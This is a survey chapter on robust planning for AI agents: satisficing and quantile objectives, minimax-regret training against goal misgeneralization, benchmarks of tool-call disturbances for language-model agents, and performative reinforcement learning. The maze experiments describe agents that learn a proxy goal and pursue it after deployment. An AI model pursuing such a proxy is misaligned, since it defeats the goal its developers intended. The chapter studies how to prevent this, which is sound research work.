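Quantile objectives lie between the average and the worst case. One is the percentile criterion from the previous section, which maximizes the return $\lambda$ that the agent reaches with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, for a chosen risk $\epsilon$. In that section $\mu$ was a posterior over kernels, but it can also represent how often different environments occur. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the criterion to the probability that an agent completes its task, and notes that a smaller risk may lower the $\lambda$ that the planner can achieve.

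In the three-policy example, the planner's choice changes abruptly with the risk the designer accepts. At 10%, the planner can ignore the outage and acts, for a return of 10. At 9%, it must cover the outage and refuses, for a return of 2. It doesn't hedge at either level. Quantiles also don't reflect how bad the excluded cases are. If acting during an outage lost 1,000, a planner with a 10% risk level would still act.

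Satisficing starts from the other end. The designer fixes an acceptable return $\tau$, and the planner chooses the policy that keeps it under the largest shift:

$$\max_\pi\ \rho_\tau(\pi),\qquad \rho_\tau(\pi)=\max\Big\{\rho:\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P_\rho}R(\pi,P)\ge\tau\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal P_\rho$ is the ambiguity set with radius $\rho$, and $\rho_\tau(\pi)$ is the critical radius of the policy $\pi$. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) introduces a version of this rule for repeated single choices. Unlike worst-case planning, the rule does not require the designer to choose a radius.

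For a threshold of 7, acting is acceptable up to an outage probability of 0.3 and hedging only up to 0.25, so the agent acts. For a threshold of 4, the limits are 0.6 and 0.625, so it hedges. Refusing always meets a threshold of 2. A demanding threshold makes the agent bolder because refusing can never earn 7. The threshold is often easier to set than a radius, because operators may know what an agent must earn to be worth running.

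*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) tested the approach on simulated insulin dosing, where the threshold was to stay within 10 mg/dl of a target blood glucose level. Its satisficing algorithm performed better when the assumed shift was too small or too large. A method given the true size of the shift can offer stronger guarantees, so satisficing is most useful when estimates of the radius are poor.

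### Training on environments with high regret

These formulas don't provide a way to find the worst environments when there are too many to list. Unsupervised environment design, a family of training methods, generates them while the agent learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used it against goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a proxy goal that matches the intended goal in nearly all training environments, then competently pursues the proxy after deployment.

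They built three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a randomly generated maze:

- **Cheese in the Corner:** the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which in most training mazes lies in the top-left corner. The proxy goal is to go to the corner.
- **Cheese on a Dish:** the cheese and a dish are usually in the same place, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- **Keys and Chests:** the mouse earns rewards for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time.

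Mazes that separate the two goals made up a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution. The experiments varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. The baseline method, domain randomization, draws mazes from this distribution and so optimizes average performance.

The regret-based methods keep a buffer of 4,096 mazes instead. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, alternates between two kinds of round. One draws new mazes from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret. The other trains the agent on mazes from the buffer and updates their regret estimates. The more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes 12 small random edits to mazes it has just used for training, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited versions that cause high regret. If the agent runs to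 the corner and ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese elsewhere cause high regret and fill the buffer.

In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of training mazes distinguished it from the right goal. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough for them to learn the right goal. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1% in Cheese in the Corner. ACCEL did so in all three worlds at every nonzero percentage tested when a program that solved each maze gave it an exact regret estimate. More training did not close the gap in Cheese on a Dish, where domain randomization with 1.5 billion steps still needed a larger share of such mazes than most regret-based methods did with 200 million.

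The exact estimate matters because developers seldom have a program that computes the best possible return. In practice, they can substitute the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a maze. In Keys and Chests, an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so this estimate was biased and steered ACCEL toward the wrong mazes, where it did worse than domain randomization. Other regret-based methods failed when informative mazes were very rare, because prioritized replay cannot keep a maze it has never drawn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could separate the goals, ACCEL succeeded even when the share of informative mazes was zero.

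Training on the lowest return instead of the highest regret failed badly. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the mazes in the buffer, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The agents did not learn to solve even ordinary mazes, probably because they almost never received a reward. Unsolvable mazes cause no regret, so the regret-based methods soon discarded them.

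The paper also proves that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of the environments it was allowed to train on. The proof assumes the agent can see which environment it is in, so that some policy has no regret anywhere. An agent that cannot tell whether an outage is under way has no such policy. In the three-policy table, even hedging has a regret of 1, and a modified bound has to add this unavoidable regret to $\varepsilon$.

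### When errors are irreversible

Developers have the strongest reason to keep planning for the worst case when a mistake is permanent. Suppose that acting during an outage deletes a customer's only copy of some data, and that the developers value this at $-1{,}000$ instead of 0. With a 10% chance of an outage, acting now averages $-91$. Acting beats hedging only if the chance of an outage is below about 0.1%. Averages and quantiles depend on this probability, which is hard to measure here. To establish with 95% confidence that it is low enough, the developers would need about 3,000 trial requests without a single outage, and each trial on the live system could destroy the data they want to protect.

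Handling many requests doesn't necessarily help either. Losses even out over thousands of requests if they are independent, but one outage can hit every copy of the agent at once. If the second source used for hedging can fail to detect the danger, refusing may be the only policy that cannot delete anything.

A robust planner's guarantee holds only while the planner is in use. Operators who see an agent earn 2 on an ordinary day, when hedging would earn 9, are likely to switch off the planner or work around it. If they replace it with an agent that always acts, the worst return becomes $-1{,}000$, whereas hedging would have guaranteed 1. An ambiguity set so wide that the agent never acts may therefore give less protection in practice than a narrower one that operators will tolerate.

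Designers can respond to both arguments by keeping the worst case as a limit and optimizing something else within it:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{P\sim\mu}\big[R(\pi,P)\big]\qquad\text{such that}\qquad \min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\ge c .$$

With a floor of $c=1$, the agent hedges regardless of whether acting during an outage earns 0 or $-1{,}000$, but with a floor of 2 it refuses. The developers then have to justify the floor, which reflects a judgment about how much loss the customer can tolerate.

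They can also apply the floor only to irreversible steps, such as deletions and payments, and let the agent read and draft freely under the average objective. This works if they classify the steps correctly. File sharing is easy to misclassify because the agent can withdraw access but cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded.

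## Building ambiguity sets for language-model agents that use tools

In the examples so far, developers could write down a table of probabilities and allow a range of values in some of its rows. They have no such table for an agent that reads requests, tool descriptions and replies in plain language. The agent's ambiguity set has to be a collection of test environments that a program can run, and most of the design work is deciding which environments to include.

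### Why there is no table to widen

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes tool use as a partially observable MDP. The hidden state contains what the user really wants, how each tool actually works and whether each service is healthy. The agent observes only the conversation, the list of available tools with their descriptions, and the output of earlier calls. An action is a tool's name and its arguments. The policy depends on the whole history $h_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_t)$ of observations and actions, since any part of it may contain information about the hidden state.

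Treating the history as the state turns this back into an ordinary MDP. Each row of the kernel then gives the probabilities of the next message, $P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$. But a message of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about $10^{470}$ forms, and long histories almost never repeat. The statistical radii described earlier need many observations of the same row, whereas an agent's developers will see most rows once or never.

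Choosing a distance is just as hard. Under total variation, a reply with an extra comma and a reply with the wrong account number are equally far from the original. A Wasserstein ball needs a distance between texts, and no standard distance reflects how much harm a change does. A similar problem arises with robots that act on camera images and written instructions. In *RobustRLlib*, the comparison of robust learning methods mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues found that blur altered only 13% of the image but cut one such robot's performance to a third of normal, while a brightness change altered the image seven times as much and barely reduced performance.

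Developers can instead write a generator, a program that takes a setting $\xi$ and builds an environment $P_\xi$. A setting might be "the search tool times out on its first call". The ambiguity set is then

$$\mathcal P=\{P_\xi:\xi\in\Xi\},$$

where $\Xi$ contains all the settings the designer considers plausible. If $\Xi$ is a short list, developers can estimate a policy's robust value by running the same tasks under every setting and taking the lowest success rate.

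They also have to decide whether the adversary picks one setting for all tasks or a separate one for each. Suppose an agent solves 70% of tasks during an outage and 70% after a tool is renamed. With one setting for all tasks, the worst-case success rate is 70%. If the adversary picks separately for each task and no task fails under both changes, it is 40%. The 40% figure assumes that every task that either change would break gets the change that breaks it, which is the same kind of implausible combination that rectangular sets allow.

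### Twenty-two ways to disturb a tool call

Zhou and colleagues built the most explicit list of settings so far. They took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks, each of which the agent can solve with a suitable tool call, and applied 22 types of disturbance to them. This produced 3,522 disturbed tasks in four families:

- **Observation (4 types):** typing errors in the user's request, or rewording of the request, the tool descriptions or the parameter descriptions.
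- **Action (6 types):** a second tool with the same name as the right one but missing or wrong details, or extra tools that look similar and do something else.
- **Reward-relevant metadata (6 types):** misleading names and descriptions of a tool's cost or speed. For example, the user asks for a cheap option, and a tool with "Budget" in its name has a description that lists a higher price.
- **Transition (6 types):** the first call returns a timeout, a rate-limit message, a login error, a server error, an unreadable reply or a reply in a changed format.

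The transition family changes what happens after a call, while the other three change what the agent reads before it acts. When the state is defined as the history, all four count as changes to the kernel.

Each type links to a reported failure in real software or to a published measurement. In one report, a user's typing error ended up in a tool name and crashed the program that dispatches calls. In another, two servers registered tools with the same name and the agent software froze. Zhou and colleagues rechecked every report, replaced two that didn't match, and list four types whose evidence is indirect. Such a report shows that a failure can happen, which is what membership in an ambiguity set requires. It doesn't show how often the failure happens, so it can't supply the weights for an average.

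Some of the disturbances are also milder than the real failures they are based on. The timeout type is based on a report that a popular framework set no time limit by default, so agents waited forever. In the benchmark, the agent promptly receives a message that the call timed out.

The 21 models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, apart from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose size is not public. Without disturbances, they solved between 52% and 78% of tasks. Observation disturbances lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, action disturbances mostly by 10 to 20, transition disturbances by about 30 and reward-relevant ones by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust. In LoopTool, a family of models trained for tool use, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 42% of tasks with transition errors and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 38%. All of these models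 are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of how well the best current agents would do.

In these results, it matters a lot whether developers look at the average or the worst case. The table shows percent accuracy for five of the models. The last two rows show 3-billion-parameter models that differ in their training data, as the next part explains.

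| Model | Undisturbed | Observation | Action | Reward-relevant | Transition | Average, all disturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9 | 71.0 | 60.5 | 28.5 | 49.8 | **52.9** |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 38.8 | 37.7 | 52.4 |
| o4-mini | 70.9 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 38.2 | 43.2 | 50.2 |
| ToolRL-DR-Full | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 46.3 |
| ToolRL | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 | 40.4 |

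Qwen3-14B has the highest average of all 21 models but scores only 28.5% on its worst family. By worst-family score, o4-mini comes first with 38.2%, followed by Qwen3-32B with 37.7% and the small ToolRL-DR-Full.

The largest drops in the reward-relevant family came from two types that add an abbreviated copy of the right tool and count only the copy as correct. In one example, the question is "What is the capital of Brazil?" and the model calls `country_info.capital`, which is still on the list. The benchmark marks this wrong because only `cou_info.cap` now counts as correct. The question expresses no preference for a cheap or fast tool, so few users would object to the model's choice. Part of the 40-point drop may therefore reflect how the benchmark defines a right answer.

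The transition scores have a similar weakness. The agent gets full credit if it makes the correct call after the error, whichever error it was. That suits a brief server fault. But if the login has expired, the same call will fail again. Asking the user to log in would be more sensible, but the agent gets no credit for it. Retrying a payment that timed out could charge the customer twice.

### Training on disturbed tasks

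Zhou and colleagues also tested a training recipe based on domain randomization. They started from ToolRL, a public method that trains a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. For each task, the model produces several answers, a program scores the tool names and arguments, and training makes the better answers more likely. Their version, ToolRL-DR, changes only the data, replacing about 4,000 ordinary tasks with disturbed ones drawn evenly from the 16 observation, action and reward-relevant types. Transition errors can't appear in this data because they arise only while a tool is running.

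Accuracy on undisturbed tasks stayed about the same. The loss from reward-relevant disturbances shrank from 45.0 to 33.1 points. The loss from transition errors shrank by about 27%, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although the model had never trained on them.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to persistence. Of the ToolRL model's 808 failures after transition errors, 380 were cases where it made no further call, often telling the user to try again later, and 428 were wrong calls. With disturbed training, the agent gave up less often (about 240 cases) but made slightly more wrong calls (about 462).

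Before any tool training, the starting model solved 37.1% of tasks with transition errors. Ordinary ToolRL training lowered this to 32.3%, while disturbed training raised it to 41.2%. More than half of the 8.9-point advantage of disturbed training therefore comes from avoiding the loss caused by ordinary training. A model trained to imitate clean examples had only about 2% accuracy after transition errors. Training only on tools that always work seems to teach a model not to try again when a tool fails.

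The recipe targets an average whose weights are partly arbitrary. Each type gets the same share of the data, and the benchmark has six reward-relevant types and four observation types, so the reward-relevant family counts one and a half times as much as the observation family. Splitting "timeout" into three types would triple its weight without making timeouts any more common.

The benchmark's scope is also narrow. Each task needs a single exchange, apart from the retry, and the error always occurs on the first call and then clears. In the terms used earlier, the adversary has a budget of one departure and must use it on the first call. When Zhou and colleagues let a timeout recur up to three times, the ToolRL model's success rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They list other failures for future versions, including tools that report success without doing anything, tools that return outdated data,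 and replies that contain hidden instructions.

"Observation" disturbances had a mild effect in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, but that family covers only requests and descriptions, so the result does not show how agents handle corrupted tool replies. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which has 15,456 tasks with one family of disturbance each, also corrupts tool replies, and this caused particularly sharp drops in performance. Two benchmarks can thus use the same label for ambiguity sets with quite different contents.

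### Noise in longer tasks

An agent has little chance to recover from a problem or make it worse in a single call. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained agents on longer customer-service tasks with two sources of noise, neither of which changed the user's goal. Simulated users could be vague, change their minds or add irrelevant details. Tools could fail, cut their output short, return wrong information or surround the answer with extra text.

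The agent attempts each training task 64 times, and at first all attempts are free of noise. For each kind of noise, the method tracks the gap between the success rates of clean and noisy attempts on the same tasks. When the gap falls below 5 percentage points, the method makes that kind of noise harder and more frequent, but noisy attempts never exceed half of the total. The method compares each attempt only with others of the same kind, so the agent isn't penalized for encountering a broken tool.

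Compared with the same learning method without noise, this raised success on noisy tests by 1 to 7 points across six service areas and two model sizes. It also raised success on clean tests by 0.5 to 3 points. An 8-billion-parameter model achieved the following success rates, in percent, on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Clean attempts only | 16.00 | 21.25 |
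| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Clean and noisy, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Clean and noisy, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Training with noise in every attempt made the agent worse at handling noise than clean training did. This seems to conflict with ToolRL-DR, where a model trained entirely on disturbed tasks did about as well as one trained on an even mixture. Task length probably explains the difference. An agent that needs one correct call will still succeed fairly often under disturbance, but one that needs many correct steps may almost never succeed, leaving it little to learn from.

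The schedule works like a radius that grows during training. The agent's progress, not evidence about deployment, limits how far it grows, so the final set may be smaller or larger than the agent needs. The test set is also close to the training noise. Several of the same researchers worked on both, and both are divided into user noise and tool noise. The gains therefore show that agents can learn to handle familiar kinds of noise, but not that this ability transfers to new kinds.

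### Nearly all perturbations, or all of them

A designer who wants more than a good average has to say how much more. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, define two standards. Let $J(\pi^\xi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under perturbation $\xi$, and let $\bar J$ be its average return over perturbations of size at most $\delta$. A policy has uniform robustness if

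$$J(\pi^\xi)\ge \bar J-\epsilon\quad\text{for every }\xi\text{ of size at most }\delta .$$

It has probabilistic robustness if the same inequality holds with probability at least $1-\beta$ when $\xi$ is drawn at random. Unlike uniform robustness, which allows no exceptions, probabilistic robustness allows rare ones.

Suppose developers test an agent in 20 equally likely environments. It solves 80% of tasks in 19 of them and 30% in the last, for an average of 77.5%. With $\epsilon$ set to 10 points and $\beta$ to 0.05, the agent meets the probabilistic standard, because its success rate is above 67.5% in 19 of the 20 environments. It fails the uniform standard because of the last environment. If the agent deletes files there that it should keep, the developers need the uniform standard or a separate limit on deletions.

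Both standards compare the agent with its own average, so an agent that fails every task in every environment meets them perfectly. They measure only consistency, so developers have to require a minimum level of success separately.

This work perturbs the agent's own network rather than the environment, because companies often compress a model before deploying it, by removing parts of the network (pruning) or storing its weights less precisely (quantization). After ordinary reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent completed 57.0% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. Removing 20% of the channels in one type of layer cut this to 2.3%. Storing the weights in six bits cut it to 45.2%.

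Wang and colleagues add random noise to those channels during training, with less noise where the agent is more sensitive. Their agent completed 60.0% of tasks uncompressed, 12.4% after pruning and 55.7% with six-bit weights. They also tried noise aimed in the direction that hurts the agent most, which is closer to worst-case training. The agent trained this way did worse than the ordinary one under every type of perturbation in the WebShop comparison. Because the aimed noise was only a rough local approximation of the worst case, this result is a reason to watch for unstable training but not a reason to reject worst-case planning.

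An ambiguity set of environments doesn't cover the effects of compressing a model after training, because compression changes the policy rather than the environment. Developers can deal with this by testing the compressed model they will deploy instead of the one they trained.

### A downturn that most agents met unprepared

Some shifts give an agent time to prepare. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a simulated lending company's finances for 132 months. Each month an agent can make up to 20 information requests and then take one action: close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or pass. Money takes one to six months to arrive. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

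Only 16% of runs by 11 language models lasted all 132 months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned from good to bad. Two finance professionals survived every time, mainly because they built up cash in the first 20 months. Among the models, only Qwen3.5-9B came close, surviving 80% of its runs, while a 397-billion-parameter version survived 20%.

Many of the failures had little to do with judging uncertainty. GPT-5.4 passed on 99.1% of its turns and never survived. The large Qwen model made many forecasts but never closed the books and delayed raising money until its cash was nearly gone. A better ambiguity set would not help an agent that doesn't act on its analysis.

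The comparison may also overstate how well people perform. Two experts with 8 and 14 years of experience checked the simulator's full course of events, and the two human players had the same years of experience. If the players were those experts, they may have known that a downturn was coming.

The simulation is a very small ambiguity set. Business figures such as revenue vary at random, but every run follows the same economic history, so the downturn always starts at the same time. An agent trained on it could learn to raise money before month 40 and fail if a recession began in month 15. Designers who want to train agents for downturns should vary the downturn's timing, depth and length.

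### Reading a perturbation list as an ambiguity set

Many benchmarks make failures independent. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), for example, rejects each tool call at random with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Suppose an agent has a main tool and a backup that each fail 10% of the time. Both fail together 1% of the time if the failures are independent, but if both tools run on one server and fail only when it does, they fail together 10% of the time and the backup is useless. An agent trained with independent failures learns to rely on backups and retries, which can all fail together in an outage.

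Combined disturbances can also do damage that separate tests miss. According to *ToolRobustBench*, developers cannot infer an agent's performance under two families of disturbance from its performance under the more harmful one. Chen and colleagues found the same with simulated robots in *RobustRLlib*. Both methods they tested on combined shifts scored lower under the combination than under any of the individual shifts, and their scores fell below half of normal.

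Zhou and colleagues found no such effect when they added typing errors to misleading tool descriptions. The ToolRL model solved 6.9% of tasks with or without them, but a success rate that low left little room for a further drop. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a more informative design, with incomplete information, noisy readings and changing conditions in one environment. Developers can vary each problem alone or together with the others.

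| Source | Environments in the set | Links between failures | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 22 single disturbances; errors hit only the first call | One type per task; no shared outages | Training: average over 16 types |
| Chen and colleagues | Unclear users and faulty tools, at rising difficulty | Random subset of replies; no shared cause | Training: average over clean and noisy attempts |
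| *AgentCE-Bench* | Three rates of rejected calls | Independent rejections | Testing only |
| Han and colleagues | One economic history with random business results | The economy affects the business and its funding together | Testing only |
| Wang and colleagues | None; the agent's network changes | Not applicable | Training: high average with few bad exceptions |

None of these projects trains for the worst environment in its set. Developers can take a simple step toward this by regularly measuring success on each family and giving the weakest one a larger share of the next round of training. To keep unsolvable tasks from absorbing the training, as they did in the maze experiments, developers can compare the agent on each family with a reference agent trained only on that family, then increase the share for the family where the agent falls furthest behind.

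Benchmark designers usually leave out unsolvable tasks. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) adopts the principle that injected failures should be disruptive but recoverable. This keeps scores meaningful, but an agent trained only on recoverable failures never learns when to stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. It also cites another benchmark that includes both permanent and temporary failures. An ambiguity set for a deployed agent needs both kinds, with credit for stopping or handing over the task when a failure is permanent.

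### From incident records to a tested set

Developers of a particular agent have better sources than a public benchmark, namely their logs of past incidents and their tool providers' release notes. The examples below show what to extract from these records.

| Record | Setting to vary | What the agent sees | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login server down for 40 minutes | Start and length of the outage | Mail, calendar and file tools all reject the login | Wait or hand over |
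| New release renames a field | Old or new version | The search tool's replies look different | Read the new field |
| Payments complete but the confirmation times out | Share of timeouts that hide a completed payment | A timeout | Check the payment before retrying |
| Cache serves old balances | Age of the data | A normal reply | Check the date before moving money |

1. **Sort the records by cause.** The login outage may appear in the logs as dozens of separate errors from three tools. If developers turn each error into its own disturbance, they lose the fact that all three tools fail together. A shared cause should be one setting that controls every tool it affects.
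2. **Write a generator for each cause.** It sits between the agent and a test copy of the tools and remembers what has happened during the task. An outage must last across several calls, and a payment that went through must still be there when the agent checks.
3. **Reproduce what the agent would really see.** This may be an error code, a long silence or a reply that looks fine. *Same Error, Different Recovery* surveyed common software that sits between tools and models and found none that rewrites or annotates failed results. Developers should therefore use the raw text from their logs and not a tidy summary of it.
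4. **Choose ranges and weights separately.** The ranges say what is possible, and developers should extend them beyond the worst incident on record. If outages have lasted up to 40 minutes, the set might include two hours. Weights matter only if the objective is an average. Records are biased toward failures that somebody noticed, so the silent ones, such as old balances, need deliberate additions.
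5. **Define success to include side effects.** In one of Chen and colleagues' robot tests, two methods performed a task equally well, at 99.6%. One stayed within its safety limit in 84% of runs and the other in none. For a tool agent, the equivalent checks are duplicate payments, unwanted messages and deleted files.
6. **Hold out one whole family.** If developers split the records at random, errors from the same outage end up in both training and testing, and the agent looks better prepared than it is. They should instead remove every record with a given cause, train on the rest, and test on the missing cause. Repeating this for each cause shows which kinds of preparation carry over.
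7. **Keep the newest releases for a final test.** Training on records up to June and testing on changes from July onward resembles deployment more closely than any split by cause.

A held-out score is hard to interpret without other scores to compare it with, and Zhou and colleagues provide a good example of such a comparison. They trained one agent on observation and action disturbances and tested it on reward-relevant ones. It solved 23.0% of tasks, compared with 18.8% for the ToolRL model trained without disturbances. An agent whose equally large training set also included reward-relevant disturbances solved 30.3%. Training only on the other families therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement achieved when reward-relevant disturbances were included.

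Developers also need enough tasks per family to tell which is worst. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If an agent were equally good under 22 disturbances and developers tested each on a separate sample of 200 tasks, the lowest score would, on average, fall about 7 points below the true rate by chance. Developers should retest the lowest-scoring family on new tasks before they redesign an agent around it.

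Success on a held-out family is evidence about causes that resemble the known ones. As with past releases, the number of causes in the records matters, not the number of tasks. The records also show how services responded to earlier agents. If training makes thousands of copies of an agent retry more persistently, they may overload a struggling server, a failure that won't appear in old incident logs.

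## When the agent's own policy changes the environment

An agent that overloads a server with retries helps cause the failure it faces. The ambiguity sets described so far contain possible environments but don't specify how the environment depends on the deployed policy. Developers can fit some reactions to an agent into this framework by including them in the state. Other reactions change the transition kernel itself, and then a robust planner can give a correct guarantee and still choose a poor policy.

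### Reactions that the state can record

Suppose a site answers a request with probability 0.9 if the agent sent nothing in the previous minute, and 0.3 otherwise. Each minute the agent either sends a request or waits, and each answer earns a reward of 1. An agent that sends a request every minute averages 0.3 per minute in the long run, while one that sends a request every other minute averages 0.45.

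If the developers leave the previous minute out of the state, they see a single success rate that seems to depend on the policy. In logs from an agent that rarely sends, that rate is 0.9. A planner that uses this estimate sends every minute, and its actual success rate is 0.3.

State augmentation solves this by adding to the state whether the agent sent a request in the last minute. The table of probabilities is then the same for every policy, so the problem is an ordinary MDP and a standard planner finds the alternating policy. Robust planning also works. If the success rate is between 0.8 and 0.95 after a minute without a request, and between 0.2 and 0.5 after a minute with one, alternating guarantees an average of 0.4 successes per minute and constant sending guarantees 0.2.

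Developers have to know what triggers the reaction, though, and be able to measure it. If a site counts requests per day, the state has to include that count, and if twenty copies of the agent share one access key, the count has to cover all twenty. If developers know only that the service reacts somehow to past behavior, the cautious choice is to model it as a history-dependent adversary instead.

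### When deployment changes the rules

Now suppose the site's operators review their traffic every few months and write new blocking rules. They base the rules on how the agent behaved over thousands of tasks, and nothing it does in its current task will change them. An MDP that covers a single task has no state to record that history.

The environment map describes such reactions by assigning to each policy $\pi$ the kernel $P_\pi$ that results from deploying it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) introduced this setting for sequential decisions and let the rewards depend on the policy as well. Its example is self-driving cars, which may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave, so that the streets differ from those the designers had in mind. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a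 survey of the related problem for predictive models, traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language. Saying "I apologize" performs an apology instead of describing one, and similarly a forecast can change what it forecasts.

The agent's return is now $R(\pi,P_\pi)$, in which the policy appears twice, and some familiar facts about MDPs no longer hold. In an ordinary MDP, some optimal policy never randomizes. Mandal and colleagues give a counterexample with one state and two actions. If the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ earns $\frac12-\epsilon\theta$ and $b$ earns $\frac12+\epsilon\theta$, so the average reward per step is

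$$\tfrac12+\epsilon\,\theta(1-2\theta).$$

This is highest at $\theta=1/4$. Taking $a$ occasionally makes $b$ more valuable, and an agent that never takes $a$ misses that benefit.

Part of the robust guarantee survives, for the same reason as with a fixed true kernel:

$$R(\pi,P_\pi)\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\qquad\text{whenever }P_\pi\in\mathcal P.$$

Developers don't know in advance which policy the planner will choose, so to be safe, the ambiguity set should contain $P_\pi$ for every policy available to the planner. The robust value is then a lower bound on the agent's return after the environment has reacted. This bound holds even if the developers don't know which policy leads to which kernel. But the planner has no way to use that information either, so it may choose a poor policy.

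### A true guarantee and a bad choice

Let an agent send requests at a rate $x$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the fastest its software allows. The site responds by blocking a share $0.8x$ of them. The agent earns 1 for each answered request, so its return is

$$x(1-0.8x).$$

The developers have run the agent only at $x=0.1$, where the site blocked 8% of requests. They allow a radius of 0.1 around this figure, so the blocked share $b$ can range from 0 to 0.18. For a fixed $b$, the return is $x(1-b)$, which is lowest at $b=0.18$. The planner therefore maximizes $0.82x$ and picks $x=1$, with a calculated worst-case return of 0.82. After deployment, the site blocks 80% of requests and the agent earns 0.20.

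Collecting more data at $x=0.1$ makes this worse. After a million requests, the statistical radius is close to zero, and the planner's guarantee for the same policy is about 0.92.

The developers can use the lower-bound argument to repair the guarantee. No rate can push the blocked share above 0.8, so they widen the range to between 0 and 0.8. The worst-case return becomes $0.2x$. The planner still picks $x=1$, with a guaranteed return of 0.20, which is exactly what the agent earns. But an agent that sends at $x=0.625$ has half of its requests blocked and earns $0.625\cdot 0.5=0.3125$, over 50% more.

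| What the planner knows about the blocked share | Rate chosen | Guaranteed return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.18 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Between 0 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Exactly $0.8x$ | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

No other radius would have led to 0.625. For every fixed $b$ below 1, the return $x(1-b)$ rises with $x$, so the planner always sends as fast as it can. Under this set, the adversary chooses the same worst share whether the agent sends slowly or quickly, so slowing down appears to gain nothing.

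The planner can also be too cautious. Suppose sending each request reduces the reward by 0.3. With the wide range, the worst case is $x(0.2-0.3)$, so the planner sends nothing and earns 0. With the narrow range, it sends at full speed with a supposed guarantee of 0.52, but it loses 0.10. The best rate is about 0.44, which earns 0.15. In this version of the problem, widening the set switches the planner from full speed to sending nothing and skips the best rate in between.

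### Stable and optimal policies

Many developers would respond to the first disappointing deployment by retraining on the new data. Mandal and colleagues define two kinds of policy that such a process might aim for. A policy $\pi_S$ is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that its own deployment produces:

$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P_{\pi_S}).$$

A policy $\pi_O$ is performatively optimal if no other policy earns more once each policy's effect on the environment counts:

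$$\pi_O\in\arg\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P_\pi).$$

If rewards also depend on the policy, they change along with the kernel in both definitions.

In the blocked-requests example, retraining settles immediately. The blocked share is 0.08 in data from $x=0.1$ and 0.8 in data from $x=1$, and the best response to either share is $x=1$. This is the only stable policy, and it earns 0.20.

The optimal rate of 0.625 is not stable under retraining. Developers who deployed it would see half of the requests blocked. If they then assumed that the blocked share would stay at 0.5, sending at full speed would appear to earn 0.50 instead of 0.3125. A routine retraining run would raise the rate to 1, and the return would fall to 0.20. The run would optimize correctly, but under the false assumption that the blocked share depends only on the site.

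A stable policy is much easier to recognize than an optimal one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking stability requires data only from the environment the policy induces, whereas checking optimality requires comparing the policy with every other policy, each in the environment that it induces. If retraining produces the same policy, that is therefore good evidence of stability but little indication of how much return the agent is missing.

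### When retraining settles

Retraining does not always converge. Mandal and colleagues prove that it does under two conditions. One is sensitivity, which limits how fast the environment changes with the policy. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $d$, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state, and require

$$\|r_d-r_{d'}\|_2\le\epsilon_r\|d-d'\|_2,\qquad \|P_d-P_{d'}\|_2\le\epsilon_p\|d-d'\|_2 .$$

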